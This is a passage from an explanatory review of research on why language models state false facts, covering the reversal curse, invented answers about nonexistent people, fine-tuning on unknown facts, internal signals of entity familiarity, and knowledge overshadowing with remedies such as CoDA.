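Models that can't reverse a fact from training can usually reverse it when it is in the prompt. *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning* (Lampinen, Chaudhry and colleagues, 2025) compared the two using Gemini 1.5 Flash and the same invented celebrities. With the whole training set in its prompt, the model got nearly all the reversals right. After fine-tuning on that set, it scored close to zero, well below the 25% expected from choosing at random among the four names. Whatever the description, it always chose a name that it had learned to produce at the end of a sentence.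 Its typical error is therefore a plausible false claim that credits a film to the wrong director.

Lampinen and colleagues attribute the difference to how in-context learning and fine-tuning generalise, but do not identify a mechanism. One likely reason is that a prompt makes the name and the description available at once, so attention can go from the description back to the name regardless of their order, whereas fine-tuning stores only what helped to predict the next word.

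The researchers use a model's ability to reverse facts in its prompt to make up for its inability to reverse facts learned in fine-tuning. They give the model the training text in its prompt, have it write out what follows, including rewordings and reversals, and add these statements to the fine-tuning data. On the questions about celebrities, this raised accuracy to about the level reached when the facts were in the prompt.

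The added text has to state the facts in question in reverse. Berglund and colleagues had already trained their models on other facts in both orders, and this did not help. *RECALL* (2025) describes a similar test in which a model was trained on every fact forwards and half of them in reverse, and scored zero on reversing the other half. The models apparently memorised the reversed statements instead of learning to reverse. In *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse*, Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues (2024) train on each text both forwards and backwards, keeping names intact, so that no new statements have to be written. In *Breaking the Reversal Curse in Autoregressive Language Models via Identity Bridge*, Ma, Huang and colleagues (2026) raised a 1-billion-parameter model's score on reversals from near zero to 50% by changing only its fine-tuning data.

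Fine-tuning alone sometimes produces correct reversals when a fact belongs to a larger body of knowledge. Lampinen and colleagues taught Gemini a hierarchy of animals and objects under nonsense names, and the model did better than chance on the reversals. They suggest that other facts helped. For example, a model that has read "birds include eagles" and "eagles have wings" can infer from the wings that eagles are birds. This inference would be statistical, since bats have wings too.

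### A failure to bind concepts

Wang and Sun (2025), in *Is the Reversal Curse a Binding Problem?*, argue that left-to-right prediction does not by itself make reversal impossible. They represented each entity in an invented world with a single vector instead of a name made of tokens. They trained ordinary transformers on many facts in both directions and on others in only one, then tested whether the models could reverse the one-direction facts. The models scored between 0.81 and 0.98, where a model would score 1 if it always ranked the right answer first and 0.5 if it always ranked it second. When the entities had two-token names, like a first name and a surname, accuracy fell to 0.0%.

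They propose two causes, both involving binding, the process of joining scattered information into one concept. The first is inconsistency. A model represents Pfeiffer in its lower layers when it reads her name and in its upper layers when it is about to produce the name, and nothing ensures that the two representations match. The experiments on two-hop questions found a similar mismatch between Japan as an output word and Japan as a country the model is reading about.

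The second cause is entanglement, in which learning about one person alters the representation of another. If a and b are the patterns of activity that two names produce inside a layer, one training step changes the first person's representation by:

change = −learning rate × (|a|² × correction for the first person + (a · b) × correction for the second)

The last term is zero only if the patterns have nothing in common, and similar names tend to produce similar patterns. Kaplan and colleagues give the same kind of explanation for how Bergadena can damage facts about Milan.

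To test the first cause, Wang and Sun trained models to predict the representation of the next concept instead of its name. These models could reverse facts, but they did worse when they had more layers or when more people shared each part of a name. Adding a memory layer that keeps different names apart improved the results considerably. The same layer did not help ordinary transformers, which suggests that inconsistency is the main obstacle. The design works only because Wang and Sun specified in advance where the concepts were, and it would have trouble with synonyms.

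### Newer models

More training data helps with well-known facts, which texts state in both orders. Golovneva and colleagues argue that it can't solve the whole problem, because many facts are too rare to appear in both orders, even in trillions of tokens. In 2026, Coda-Forno and colleagues still found near-zero accuracy on reversals after ordinary fine-tuning of Gemma-3 4B. The usual training method therefore still has this weakness, but because the model is small, the result doesn't show how often the largest current models fail.

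Written reasoning also helps less with reversing a relation than with chaining. A model can check the answer "Tom Cruise" by recalling who his mother is, but only after it has produced his name.

### Reversing what should not be reversed

Logicians call the step from "all A are B" to "all B are A" an illicit conversion. It can turn true premises into a false conclusion:

All dogs are animals.

No dogs are cats.

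Therefore, no cats are animals.

The conclusion would follow if all animals were dogs. Ando and Mineshima (2026), in *Do Diagrams Help Large Language Models Reason?*, gave two models from 2024 a set of 285 such arguments and asked whether each conclusion followed, contradicted the premises or did neither. They report that both models did worse on problems that invite a conversion than on the rest, though for Claude 3.5 Sonnet the difference was tiny (84.2% against 84.6%). But the right answer to all the conversion problems is "neither", while most of the other problems have a different answer. Their percentages imply the following breakdown:

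| Correct answer | Problems | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Follows | 95 | 97.9% | 81.1% |
| Contradicts | 95 | 92.6% | 100% |
| Neither, and a conversion is tempting | 19 | 84.2% | 52.6% |
| Neither, other problems | 76 | 57.9% | 18.4% |

Among problems where nothing follows, the models did better on those where converting a premise would suggest a conclusion. Their main weakness seems to be that they too rarely answer that nothing follows, and conversion explains only some of their errors. *A Systematic Analysis of Large Language Models as Soft Reasoners* (2024) similarly found that illicit conversion could account for 58% of a fine-tuned Llama 3 model's mistakes on valid arguments, but fitted its mistakes on invalid ones less well.

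These errors matter for the remedy that adds inferred statements to training data. If the model writing those statements reverses "all dogs are animals" into "all animals are dogs", a model trained on them will learn the false claim as fact.

For antisymmetric relations, the corresponding error is to swap the names and keep the relation word. Yuan and Vlachos tested whether models recognise, for example, that if a station is part of a rail network, the network can't be part of the station. RoBERTa-Large, an older and much smaller model, scored 48.3%, while guessing would score 50%. After retraining on as few as 48 examples, it scored 100%. But the test covers only 14 relations, so the model could succeed by memorising which ones are symmetric.

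Efeoglu and Paschke asked five small open models to identify the relation between two people in thousands of sentences, including one about Niels Bohr and his son Aage. The options included both "child" and "father", and the models often chose the wrong direction. However, some of the scores are too low to take at face value. Qwen2.5-7B scored under 1% in one condition, far worse than guessing, which suggests that it consistently interpreted the question in the reverse direction. The question is ambiguous. The answer marked correct for the relation from Aage to Niels Bohr is "child", but one version of the prompt defines "child" as meaning that the first person has the second as a child. By that definition, the answer should be "father".

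Some false reversals can be detected without knowing the facts. *Ontology-Driven Structural Regularization for Document-Level Relation Extraction* (2026) counts a violation when the facts extracted from a document include an asymmetric relation in both directions, such as two people who are each the other's father. At least one of the two claims must be false, but the check doesn't show which, and it misses a false reversal when the claim in the other direction wasn't also extracted.

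## Inventing an attribute for an unknown entity

Models often answer questions about people or places that don't exist, usually with something of the right type. Unlike when a model fails to reverse a fact, there is no fact in its training data to retrieve. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, gave Claude 3.5 Haiku the words "Michael Batkin plays the sport of" as plain text to continue. The model had no information about anyone with that name, but it continued with "Pickleball".

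Naming a sport is a sensible response in pretraining because text that begins this way nearly always continues with one, even when nothing favours one sport over another. When the researchers asked about Batkin in the chat format, the model produced an apology and a statement that it could not find a definite record of him. An explanation of invented answers therefore has to cover both where the answer comes from and why a model sometimes gives it instead of declining.

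### How training leads to confident guesses

Zucchet, Bornschein and colleagues (2025), in *How do language models learn facts?*, tracked what a small model had learned at each stage of training. They adapted the invented biographies from *Physics of Language Models*, typically using 64,000 people and varying the wording each time. No fact about a person could be worked out from the others, so the model could predict someone's university only by having read about that person. Learning took place in three phases:

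1. The model quickly learns how common each answer is for each relation. After "James Frida Zhu is a native of", it predicts a city, but its probabilities are the same for everyone.
2. Its predictions then stop improving for a while. The more people the training text describes, the longer this pause lasts.
3. It learns individual facts, such as that Zhu comes from Shanghai.

In the first phase, the model attends mainly to the words that express the relation, which are enough to predict the type of answer. During the pause, it learns to attend to the name. To test whether attention was holding back learning, the researchers trained a new model with attention patterns from one that had completed the pause. The new model learned individual facts without pausing. The pause was shorter when some people appeared more often than others, which may partly explain why Allen-Zhu and Li's "celebrities"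 made facts about other people easier to use.

At the end of the first phase, the model's predictions about an unknown person match how common each answer is, which is the best it can do. The predictions get worse once the model starts learning individual facts. Zucchet and colleagues tested the model on 16,000 people it had never read about. It began giving confident wrong answers about them at about the same time as it began giving correct answers about the people in its training text.

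The measure they used, loss, depends on the probability that the model gives to the correct answer:

loss = −ln P(correct answer)

Suppose there are ten equally common birthplaces. A model that gives each one a probability of 10% has a loss of 2.30. A model that gives 91% to a city chosen at random and 1% to each of the others is also right one time in ten, but its average loss is much higher:

0.1 × 0.094 + 0.9 × 4.605 = 4.15

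A loss above 2.30 means that the model is overconfident, which the researchers call a hallucination in this experiment. The model was still less confident about unknown people than about people in its training data, so its probabilities gave some indication that an answer might be wrong.

It is unclear which people in the training text influence a model's answer about a new name. Zucchet and colleagues suggest, but did not test, that storing more people in a memory of the same size would move their representations closer together and make a new name harder to tell apart from a stored one.

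### Linear relations and invented answers

Language models invent attributes more often for some relations than for others, and Lu and colleagues proposed that this depends on how linear the relation is. If a single linear map turns most subjects into the right objects, a model can apply it to an unknown subject and get a plausible result. Without such a map, the model may be more likely to decline to answer.

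To test the idea, researchers created SyntHal, a set of 3,000 questions covering 15 relations, with 200 made-up subjects for each. The questions include "Who is the CEO of Dalete Systems?" and "What country is Tedoso Hall in?" A search of Wikipedia and Wikidata flagged only five subjects as possibly real, all of them superheroes, such as Captain Lake. A model should decline to answer every question, so any specific answer counts as a hallucination. Another model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, labeled the responses, and its labels matched the researchers' on all 200 they checked.

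They measured each relation's linearity using real facts. After fitting a map to three quarters of the facts, they tested it on the rest:

linearity = average of [cos(Ws + b, o) − cos(s, o)]

Here s and o are the hidden states of the subject and the object, and W and b define the map. The function cos measures how similar two lists of numbers are in direction, with 1 meaning the same direction and 0 meaning no similarity. The score measures how much closer in direction the map brings the subject's hidden state to the correct object's. It correlated with faithfulness, the measure that Hernandez and colleagues used, at 0.86 to 0.90.

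In all four models, more linear relations led to more invented answers. The correlations in this table are across the 15 relations, and the other columns give the average share of questions that each model answered with an invention:

| Model | Correlation with linearity | Told to give a short phrase | No instruction | Told to answer only if it knows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-7B | 0.66 | 63.5% | 37.8% | 0.0% |
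| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.58 | 20.5% | 0.1% | under 0.1% |
| Mistral-7B | 0.84 | 48.0% | 26.7% | 3.9% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.60 | 87.1% | 27.2% | 0.0% |

The correlations come from the main test, which instructed the models to answer with a single short phrase. The correlation also appeared in two larger Mistral models, with 24 and 123 billion parameters. When the models received no instruction, it remained in three of the four models, and Llama gave too few invented answers for a meaningful comparison.

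Telling the models to answer only if they knew almost eliminated the inventions. But every question in SyntHal is unanswerable, so a model could get a perfect score by always declining. The result doesn't show how many correct answers this instruction would prevent on ordinary questions.

The model's invented answers also differ in whether they name something real. The relation from a star to its constellation has a linearity score of 0.92, and the model placed the made-up star Bolo-03459 in Scorpius, a real constellation. The relation from a company to its chief executive has a score of 0.62, and for Dalete Systems the model answered "Golan Vekstein", making up both the person and the connection to the company.

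Lu and colleagues found a similar pattern in 13,960 wrong answers about real subjects. They counted an answer as plausible if it named a real thing of the right type, and 81% of the answers did. For example, one model said that Nike developed the iISO flash shoe, a camera fitting. Wrong answers were more often plausible when the relation was more linear, with correlations of 0.75 to 0.82. When the models gave an answer, it was also more likely to be correct for linear relations.

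The definition of "plausible" may explain part of the result about plausible errors. "Salomon Menuhin", given as the father of the violinist Yehudi Menuhin, counts as implausible because no publicly known person has that name, though most readers would probably find it convincing. A model can easily make up a name that belongs to nobody but is much less likely to make up a country. Relations whose answers are people also tend to be less linear.

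### Is linearity the cause?

The proposed mechanism fits the earlier example of a linear map, which still produced the name of a country when the town's hidden state was uninformative. With so little information about the town, a common answer or a weak association with the town's name could be enough to determine which country the map produced.

Lu and colleagues say they have no direct evidence for this mechanism. They did not change how linear a relation was, or apply the maps to the made-up subjects to check whether Bolo-03459 would give Scorpius. Their evidence is a correlation across only 15 relations, though it stayed positive in every model when they left out any one relation.

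The number of possible answers might also explain the link between linearity and invention. A relation with few possible answers may be easier both to fit with a linear map and to guess. There are only 88 official constellations, for example, while a chief executive could have almost any name. The researchers repeated their analysis with six different controls for the number and spread of answers. Linearity still significantly predicted invention with five of them. With the sixth, a count that gives less weight to rare answers, the link was weaker and no longer statistically significant (p = 0.088).

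### Fine-tuning on facts a model does not know

Fine-tuning also affects whether a model guesses or declines. The example answers in fine-tuning data often contain facts that the model did not learn in pretraining. By 2023, several researchers suspected that such examples teach a model to make claims it has no basis for. *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?* (Gekhman, Yona and colleagues, 2024) tested this on one of Google's PaLM 2 models.

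The researchers first tested what the model knew. They asked each question with ten different sets of examples in the prompt and collected 17 answers for each set. They counted a fact as unknown if none of the 170 answers was correct. They then fine-tuned the model on training sets with different proportions of unknown facts and tested it on other questions.

The model learned the unknown facts much more slowly than the known ones. If the researchers stopped training when accuracy on a separate set of questions was highest, the unknown facts did almost no harm, because the model had learned few of them. With longer training, its accuracy fell roughly in proportion to the number of unknown facts it had learned:

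accuracy in % ≈ 36.9 + 7.3 × K − 8.3 × U

K and U are the known and unknown facts that the model has learned, each as a share of the whole fine-tuning set. If half of the set is unknown, learning that half lowers accuracy by about four percentage points. The measured drop for such a set was similar, from 43.0% to 38.8%. Accuracy also fell on relations that were not in the fine-tuning set, so learning the locations of unfamiliar places could make a model worse at naming company founders.

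Replacing the answers to the unknown questions with "I don't know" prevented the fall in accuracy. At the best stopping point, the model answered 58.7% of the test questions and got 61.8% of those right. It therefore answered about 36% of all the questions correctly, compared with 43% for the model trained on the real answers. But it gave wrong answers to only about 22%, compared with 57%.

This experiment measured errors on factual questions in general, not on questions about made-up subjects. Research by Kang and others, which Gekhman and colleagues discuss, applies more directly. It found that when fine-tuned models faced questions they could not answer, they responded much as they had been trained to respond to unknown examples. A model trained to give specific answers to those examples should therefore give specific answers to other questions it cannot answer, while one trained to say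 "I don't know" should decline more often.

Models still differ greatly in how they handle unknown entities. *The Model Knows Your Project, Not You* (2026) finds that some of the models it compares often decline to give a biography, while others, which it calls fluent hallucinators, always produce a confident one.

### Why new facts damage old ones

Learning new facts can make a model worse at recalling old ones. Kaplan and colleagues attributed this to interference between subjects with similar representations. Zucchet and colleagues found that when they fine-tuned their model on new people, its performance on the original ones collapsed within a few hundred steps, before it had learned much about the new ones. The model's attention patterns hardly changed, and a small network without attention behaved the same way, so Zucchet and colleagues concluded that the damage is mainly in the feed-forward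 networks, which store the facts.

Dang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs*, found that attention did change after fine-tuning on new facts. Their models attended less to the person's name in a question, and larger declines were associated with more errors. Such a model relies more on the rest of the question, which indicates the type of answer but not the person. The model in the earlier experiment behaved similarly in its first phase of learning.

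Both findings may be right. Dang and colleagues fine-tuned their models on questions and answers, whereas Zucchet and colleagues continued training their model on the same kind of biographies as before, which put little pressure on its attention patterns to change.

Dang and colleagues also found that when all the fine-tuning examples for one attribute, such as university, were new to the model, its accuracy on that attribute fell by more than half. Even a small number of new facts did serious harm without known facts about the same attribute alongside them. Adding a few known facts late in training restored much of the model's attention to names and reduced the errors.

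### Signals that a name is known

To decline to answer only when it should, a model needs some internal signal of whether it can recall facts about the subject. In *Do I Know This Entity?*, Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024) found such signals in Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1 models. They used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a hidden state into a sum of directions, only a few of which are active at a time.

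The researchers asked the models about basketball players, films, cities and songs. They counted a subject as known if a model got at least two facts about it right, and as unknown if it got every fact wrong. One direction was active almost only on known names, such as "Michael Jordan" and "12 Angry Men", and another almost only on unknown ones, such as "Michael Joordan" and "20 Angry Men". This was true for all four types of subject.

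To find out whether these directions affect what a model does, the researchers changed its hidden state at the end of the name and at the tokens that follow the question:

new hidden state = old hidden state + α · d

Here d is one of the two directions and α sets the strength of the change. Adding the "unknown" direction made the chat version of Gemma 2 2B decline almost all of 100 questions about unknown subjects, as well as a question about a well-known basketball player. Removing this direction from the model's weights made it decline far less often.

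Adding the "known" direction had a smaller effect overall, but it could make the model invent an answer about Wilson Brown, a player who does not exist. Without it, the model declined to answer. The effects were weaker in the larger Gemma model and in Llama.

Ferrando and colleagues found both directions in the base model, which had not been fine-tuned for chat. Fine-tuning therefore seems to have taught the model to decline by using a signal it had already developed in pretraining.

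The signal also affects recall. When the model answers a question, some of its later layers use attention to copy facts from the last token of the name to the end of the prompt. These layers attend more to known names than to unknown ones. Adding the "unknown" direction reduced this attention even when the name was known, so the direction may make a model less able to retrieve a fact as well as more likely to decline to answer.

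### Declining by default

Lindsey and colleagues studied how the signal leads to a response in Claude 3.5 Haiku by tracing connections between the model's features, which are patterns of activity that each represent a concept. In the chat format, a group of "can't answer" features is active by default, and features for unknown names strengthen it. A familiar name activates "known answer" features, which suppress the "can't answer" ones.

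The answer itself comes from separate pathways. The word "sport" in the question makes the names of sports more probable, whoever the question is about. For Michael Jordan, a second pathway makes basketball in particular more probable. For Michael Batkin, only the general pathway is active, and the "can't answer" features outweigh it. Strengthening the "known answer" features in the question about Batkin made the model name a seemingly random sport, in one case chess. Much like the constant in a linear relation map, the general pathway supplies the type of answer without using any information about the subject.

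Weakening the "known answer" features in the question about Jordan sometimes led to replies such as "Hypothetical", but strengthening the "unknown name" features unexpectedly failed to make the model decline. Most interventions had to be much larger than the model's normal activity to have an interesting effect. Lindsey and colleagues conclude that they have found only part of the mechanism.

Familiarity with the name can't explain all the differences between relations in SyntHal. Lu and colleagues generated people's names by the same rule for every relation, but models declined some questions about people more often than others. A pathway that produces an answer may compete with one that produces a refusal. If linear relations strengthen the answering pathway, models would answer questions about those relations more often, even when the names are equally unfamiliar. This would connect the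 two sets of findings, but none of these experiments tested it.

### A familiar name with a missing fact

A model can recognise a name without having learned the fact it is asked for. Lindsey and colleagues asked Claude 3.5 Haiku to name a paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher. It answered with "ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks", a famous paper that he did not write. The guess is plausible because Karpathy is known for his work on the same subject. When asked the same question about Josh Batson, a co-author of *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, the model answered that it could not confidently name a paper.

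Karpathy's name weakly activated several of the features that Jordan's name activates, and these shared features suppressed the "can't answer" features. When the researchers weakened the shared features enough, the model declined to name a paper. In this case, the model had failed to decline because it recognized the name, even though it lacked the fact it needed.

Ferrando and colleagues' definition of a known subject has the same gap. They count a player as known if the model gets two facts about the player right, even if it never learned where the player was born. So they also looked for a direction that predicts whether a particular answer will be wrong. The best one in an earlier Gemma chat model was about 73% accurate at distinguishing a question the model would answer correctly from one it would get wrong, compared with 50% for guessing.

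*Graded Entity-Familiarity Readouts in Language Models* (2026) warns that a system that declines to answer whenever a name seems unfamiliar will decline more often on lesser-known subjects, including some questions it might have answered correctly. It also found that changing a model's hidden states can stop the model from declining as easily as it can make it decline.

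## General patterns that override exceptions and rarer facts

A model can also give a false answer about a familiar subject when that subject is an exception to a general pattern. Most birds fly, so a model that treats penguins like other birds will answer that they fly too. This can happen even when the training text states the exception.

### The penguin example

Suppose a network has to learn this table, in which 1 means yes and 0 means no:

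| | Has wings | Flies |
|---|---|---|
| Canary | 1 | 1 |
| Robin | 1 | 1 |
| Penguin | 1 | 0 |

The simplest way to approximate the table is with a single pattern, which fixes the ratio between the two columns and gives each bird its own strength. The approximation with the smallest total squared error is:

Canary and robin: 1.40 × (0.79, 0.62) ≈ (1.11, 0.86)

Penguin: 0.79 × (0.79, 0.62) ≈ (0.62, 0.49)

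Wings and flight go together in two of the three rows, so the pattern includes both. It can represent the penguin's wings only by also giving the penguin some ability to fly, and the result is 0.49 instead of 0. A further pattern corrects this:

Canary and robin: (−0.11, 0.14)

Penguin: (0.38, −0.49)

Adding the correction to the main pattern gives the original table. The singular value, or strength, of the main pattern is 2.14, and that of the correction is 0.66.

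### Why broad patterns come first

Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli (2018), in *A mathematical theory of semantic development in deep neural networks*, used this kind of decomposition to calculate what a network has learned at each point in training. They studied deep linear networks, which predict an item's properties by multiplying its input by two matrices in turn. If the weights start out very small, the time needed to learn a pattern of strength s is:

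time ≈ (τ / s) · ln(s / ε)

Here τ sets the unit of time and ε is the small strength at which every pattern starts. With ε at 0.01, the network learns the main pattern in the bird table after about 2.5 units of time and the correction after about 6.3. In between, its prediction that penguins fly rises towards 0.49 and then falls back to zero. The network makes this error even though penguins are flightless in every example about them.

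Saxe and colleagues proved that a network with only one matrix never makes this kind of error during training. It learns all patterns at the same rate, so the main pattern's 0.49 and the correction's −0.49 grow together and always cancel out.

Saxe and colleagues give the example of a network learning about a canary, a salmon, an oak and a rose. The network separates animals from plants before it separates birds from fish, so for a while it predicts that salmon can fly. They compare this with beliefs psychologists have found in children, such as that worms have bones, which no child could have learned from experience. They also showed that when items belong to a tree of categories, the broader distinctions have larger singular values, so the network learns them first.

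In this theory the errors are temporary. If the theory also holds for language models, their lasting errors should mainly be about exceptions that the model has read too rarely to learn.

### Property inheritance in language models

In *Latent Taxonomies*, Sobotka, Goliakova and colleagues (2026) tested whether ordinary language models also learn categories and generalize properties across their members. They invented eight entities with nonsense names and arranged them in a tree, so that entities on neighbouring branches shared more properties. They then continued pretraining models with 70 million to 7 billion parameters on data that included sentences about these entities.

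The training text also gave one entity an extra property, as in "bisder chubbles bragely", and did not mention this property for its closest neighbour, ruper. The researchers measured whether the models extended it to ruper:

advantage = log P(neighbour's property | ruper) − average log P(distant entities' properties | ruper)

The models preferred the neighbour's property, and this preference disappeared when the researchers removed the shared properties that defined the categories. The researchers could reconstruct the whole tree from the entities' hidden states in a 1-billion-parameter model, as the theory of Saxe and colleagues predicts.

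The advantage was greater in models with more pretraining, but smaller in larger models trained on the same data. Larger models memorised the individual facts faster, which may have made them rely less on categories. The invented tree contained no exceptions, so the experiment shows how properties spread but not what happens when the training data also states that ruper lacks the property.

### Contexts that should cancel a pattern

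The text sometimes gives a reason why a general pattern should not apply. Mun, Sap and Elazar (2026), in *LECAT*, tested whether models take such reasons into account, using 199 pairs of a category and a feature, such as airplanes and "fast". A model should give "fast" a lower probability as it moves down this list:

- Airplanes with strong engines are
- Airplanes are, or red airplanes are
- Airplanes with broken engines are
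- Slow airplanes are

Twelve models with up to 32 billion parameters did this poorly. They gave the feature a lower probability in the "broken engines" type of context than in the "red" type for only 45% to 58% of the pairs (chance is 50%). They gave it a higher probability in the "broken engines" type than in the "slow" type for only 10% to 24%, so the feature was usually more probable when the text directly contradicted it. This may be partly because words like "slow" and "fast" often appear together. Larger models were better at ignoring irrelevant details such as colour, but no better at responding to relevant ones.

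Mun and colleagues tested how training text affects this by training a small model on children's stories with two invented categories added, including fast things called pezzdens. When the text only repeated the rule, the model kept it in 90% of the tests with irrelevant details, but a strengthening context raised the feature's probability only 3% of the time. When the text contained only unexplained exceptions, the model kept the rule in just 17% of the tests with irrelevant details. A mixture of plain statements, examples, exceptions and explanations gave the best overall result, but this was only 51%. The model seems to need text that establishes the rule as well as text that shows when it fails.

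### Generic statements

"Birds fly" is a generic statement, which links a kind to a property without specifying how many members have it. One penguin makes "all birds fly" false but leaves "birds fly" acceptable. Someone who knows only that Tweety is a bird can reasonably infer that Tweety flies, and withdraw the conclusion on learning that Tweety is a penguin. Logicians call this default reasoning. It is not entailment, because the conclusion can be false even when the premises are true. It is not simply statistical inference either, because the truth of a generic statement does not depend only on how many members have the property.

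Kirkpatrick and Sterken (2025), in *Generics and Default Reasoning in Large Language Models*, gave 28 models a set of such arguments, including the one about Tweety the penguin. The best, Claude 3 Opus and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, answered 96% of the uncontroversial ones correctly. Most models had more trouble recognising how strong an inference was. These are average scores for the simplest type of argument:

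| Premise | Question | Correct answer | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cats are cute, and Chuck is a cat | Can we reasonably infer that Chuck is cute? | Yes | 80.5% |
| Cats are cute, and Chuck is a cat | Does it follow deductively? | No | 25.1% |
| All cats are cute, and Chuck is a cat | Does it follow deductively? | Yes | 74.8% |

The models may have read "cats" as "all cats", but some may simply have tended to answer yes. Asking the better models to write out their reasoning lowered their accuracy by 11 points on average. In some of the wrong answers the researchers examined, the model treated an exception as disproving the generic statement. All these models date from 2024 or earlier.

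*Are LLMs classical or nonmonotonic reasoners?* (2024) tests the other direction by telling a model that penguins don't fly and asking whether "Birds fly" is still true. *Why Do LLMs Accept Generics?* (Abassy, Feng and colleagues, 2026) reports that models often changed their answers even after an unrelated statement or a supporting one such as "Owls fly". A changed answer is therefore weak evidence that a model has understood the exception.

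Abassy and colleagues tested twelve models, including Gemini 3.8 Flash and Qwen3.8-Flash from 2026, to find out why they accept some generic statements and reject others. They compared the models with a formula from an earlier study of people:

acceptability = −1.81 + 0.04P + 1.16C − 0.01(P × C)

P is the percentage chance that a member of the kind has the property. C, from −3 to 3, measures how strongly the property indicates that kind rather than similar ones. Raising P from 10 to 90 adds 4.8 points when C is −2, but only 1.2 when C is 2.5. People therefore accept "Mosquitoes carry malaria", although few mosquitoes do, and reject "Canadians are right-handed", although most Canadians are.

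The models combined the two factors in much the same way, though less clearly, and gave most weight to whether a statement was factually true. Most of the larger models rejected the statement about Canadians. The study did not test inferences about individuals, but its examples show why such inferences are risky. A model that correctly accepts "Mosquitoes carry malaria" can still wrongly conclude that a particular mosquito carries it.

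### Knowledge overshadowing

A common association can also displace a rarer fact when a prompt contains two conditions and the model responds to only one. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Knowledge Overshadowing Causes Amalgamated Hallucination in Large Language Models*, asked OLMo-7B to name outstanding black scientists, and it listed white or Asian people. The model's training text contained about 15,000 mentions of black scientists, compared with 121,000 of other scientists. When the researchers asked who was *not* a theoretical physicist known for the theory of relativity, the model named Albert Einstein.

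To control the frequencies, the researchers fine-tuned models on invented facts in which one answer was 10 to 100 times as common as another. They measured how often the common answer replaced the rare one:

R = P(common answer | prompt for the rare fact) / P(common answer | prompt for the common fact)

The denominator adjusts for how well the model learned the common fact. These are two of the results for the locations of events:

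| Model | 10 to 1 | 25 to 1 | 50 to 1 | 100 to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 51.2% | 59.4% | 67.8% | 74.4% |
| Pythia-410M | 30.4% | 33.6% | 42.6% | 60.0% |

The rare facts were also in the training data, so the models had read the right answers.

In a later paper, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *The Law of Knowledge Overshadowing*, proposed that R rises with the logarithm of three quantities:

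R(P) = α · log(P / P₀)

R(L) = β · log(L / L₀)

R(S) = γ · log(S / S₀)

The other symbols are constants estimated from experiments. The three quantities are:

- P, the relative popularity: how many examples of the common fact there are for each example of the rare one.
- L, the relative length: the number of tokens in the prompt divided by the number that distinguish the rare fact. In "A famous singer in North Korea is", only "singer" distinguishes it, so L is 7. A model answered this prompt with Kim Jong Un, who is a politician.
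- S, the number of parameters in the model.

For Llama-2-7B, R rose by 23.2 percentage points when the popularity ratio went from 10:1 to 100:1. If R rises linearly with the logarithm of that ratio, it should be 60.4% at 25:1 and 67.4% at 50:1, and both are within about a point of the measured values. But the law can't hold at every ratio, because R would pass 100% just above 1,000:1.

Zhang and colleagues estimated the law by training models from scratch on random sequences of tokens, changing one quantity at a time. They then used it to predict error rates for models fine-tuned on ordinary sentences, and the predictions were off by 8% of the actual rate on average.

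The evidence about model size is less clear. In the 2024 experiment on random sequences, Pythia models with 160 million to 1.4 billion parameters had average rates between 77% and 79%, and the 2.8-billion-parameter model had 82%. Larger models from other families had higher rates, but they differ in more than size. Zhang and colleagues argue that larger models compress rare facts into common patterns, whereas Sobotka and colleagues found that larger models rely less on shared categories. The experiments measure different things, since only Zhang and colleagues' models had been exposed to a fact that conflicted with the pattern.

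Slow learning may not be the whole explanation for overshadowing either. The networks in Saxe and colleagues' theory eventually learn every exception, but Zhang and colleagues trained their models until they stopped improving, and the errors remained. They attribute the errors to the model overgeneralising the common fact, and support this with a proof that a model generalises a fact better when the fact has more examples and a longer shared context. However, the proof concerns only the common fact and does not show that the common fact must displace the rare one.

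### Subtracting the common association

The remedy that Zhang and colleagues propose, CoDA, changes how a model chooses its next token and needs no further training. Suppose someone asks for a famous African researcher in machine learning, and the model is about to name Yoshua Bengio, who is Canadian. CoDA works roughly as follows:

1. Hide one part of the prompt at a time, such as "African", and calculate the next-token probabilities again.
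2. Compare the two sets of probabilities to determine whether the hidden word was having too little effect.
3. If so, score each candidate by how much the word increases its probability:

score = log P(candidate | full prompt) − log P(candidate | prompt without "African")

For example, Bengio might have a probability of 30% with the full prompt and 40% without "African", while an African researcher has 10% and 2%. The scores are −0.29 and 1.61, so the model now names the African researcher. CoDA ignores candidates with less than 1% of the top candidate's probability, because otherwise the subtraction could favour a very unlikely word. It therefore can't recover a fact to which the model gives almost no probability.

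In one test, a model must end a proverb with an unusual word, such as completing "Actions speak louder than" with "thoughts". CoDA raised the accuracy of Llama-2-7B from 28.8% to 41.9%, while written reasoning raised it to only 30.1%. The largest gain was on the researchers' own artificial data, where Mistral-7B went from 21.6% to 49.5%.

Larger models can make similar errors. GPT-4o correctly gave a dead cat no chance of being alive when someone opens Schrödinger's box, but it answered 50% when the word "dead" was part of a longer description. The researchers report only single prompts for GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen, so it is unclear how often these models make such errors.

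### Surnames as misleading cues

Names can cause a similar problem. A model that predicts that everyone whose surname ends in "-kov" was born in Russia may usually be right, so its average accuracy looks good, but it is wrong about everyone with such a surname who was born elsewhere.

Wang and colleagues trained models from scratch on invented profiles that linked surnames to attributes, and continued training an existing model, SmolLM2-1.7B, on such profiles. The existing model's false answers also became harder to detect as the link between surnames and attributes became stronger.

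A nationality can be a misleading cue. Among the 199 pairs that Mun and colleagues tested, the stereotype that Japanese people are hardworking was one of the three with the lowest scores in both families of models. The models' predictions about it responded especially poorly to context.

### Confabulation and semantic illusion

If a model wrongly says that someone named Petkov was born in Russia, it may never have read where this person was born, or it may have read it and still answered from the surname. Kim, Gal and colleagues (2026), in *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?*, propose a way to separate such cases. They ask the same question in different words, with different instructions and with different settings for choosing tokens, and then classify the original wrong answer:

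- It is a semantic illusion if at least one of these attempts gives the correct answer.
- It is a confabulation if every attempt gives a wrong answer without expressing doubt.
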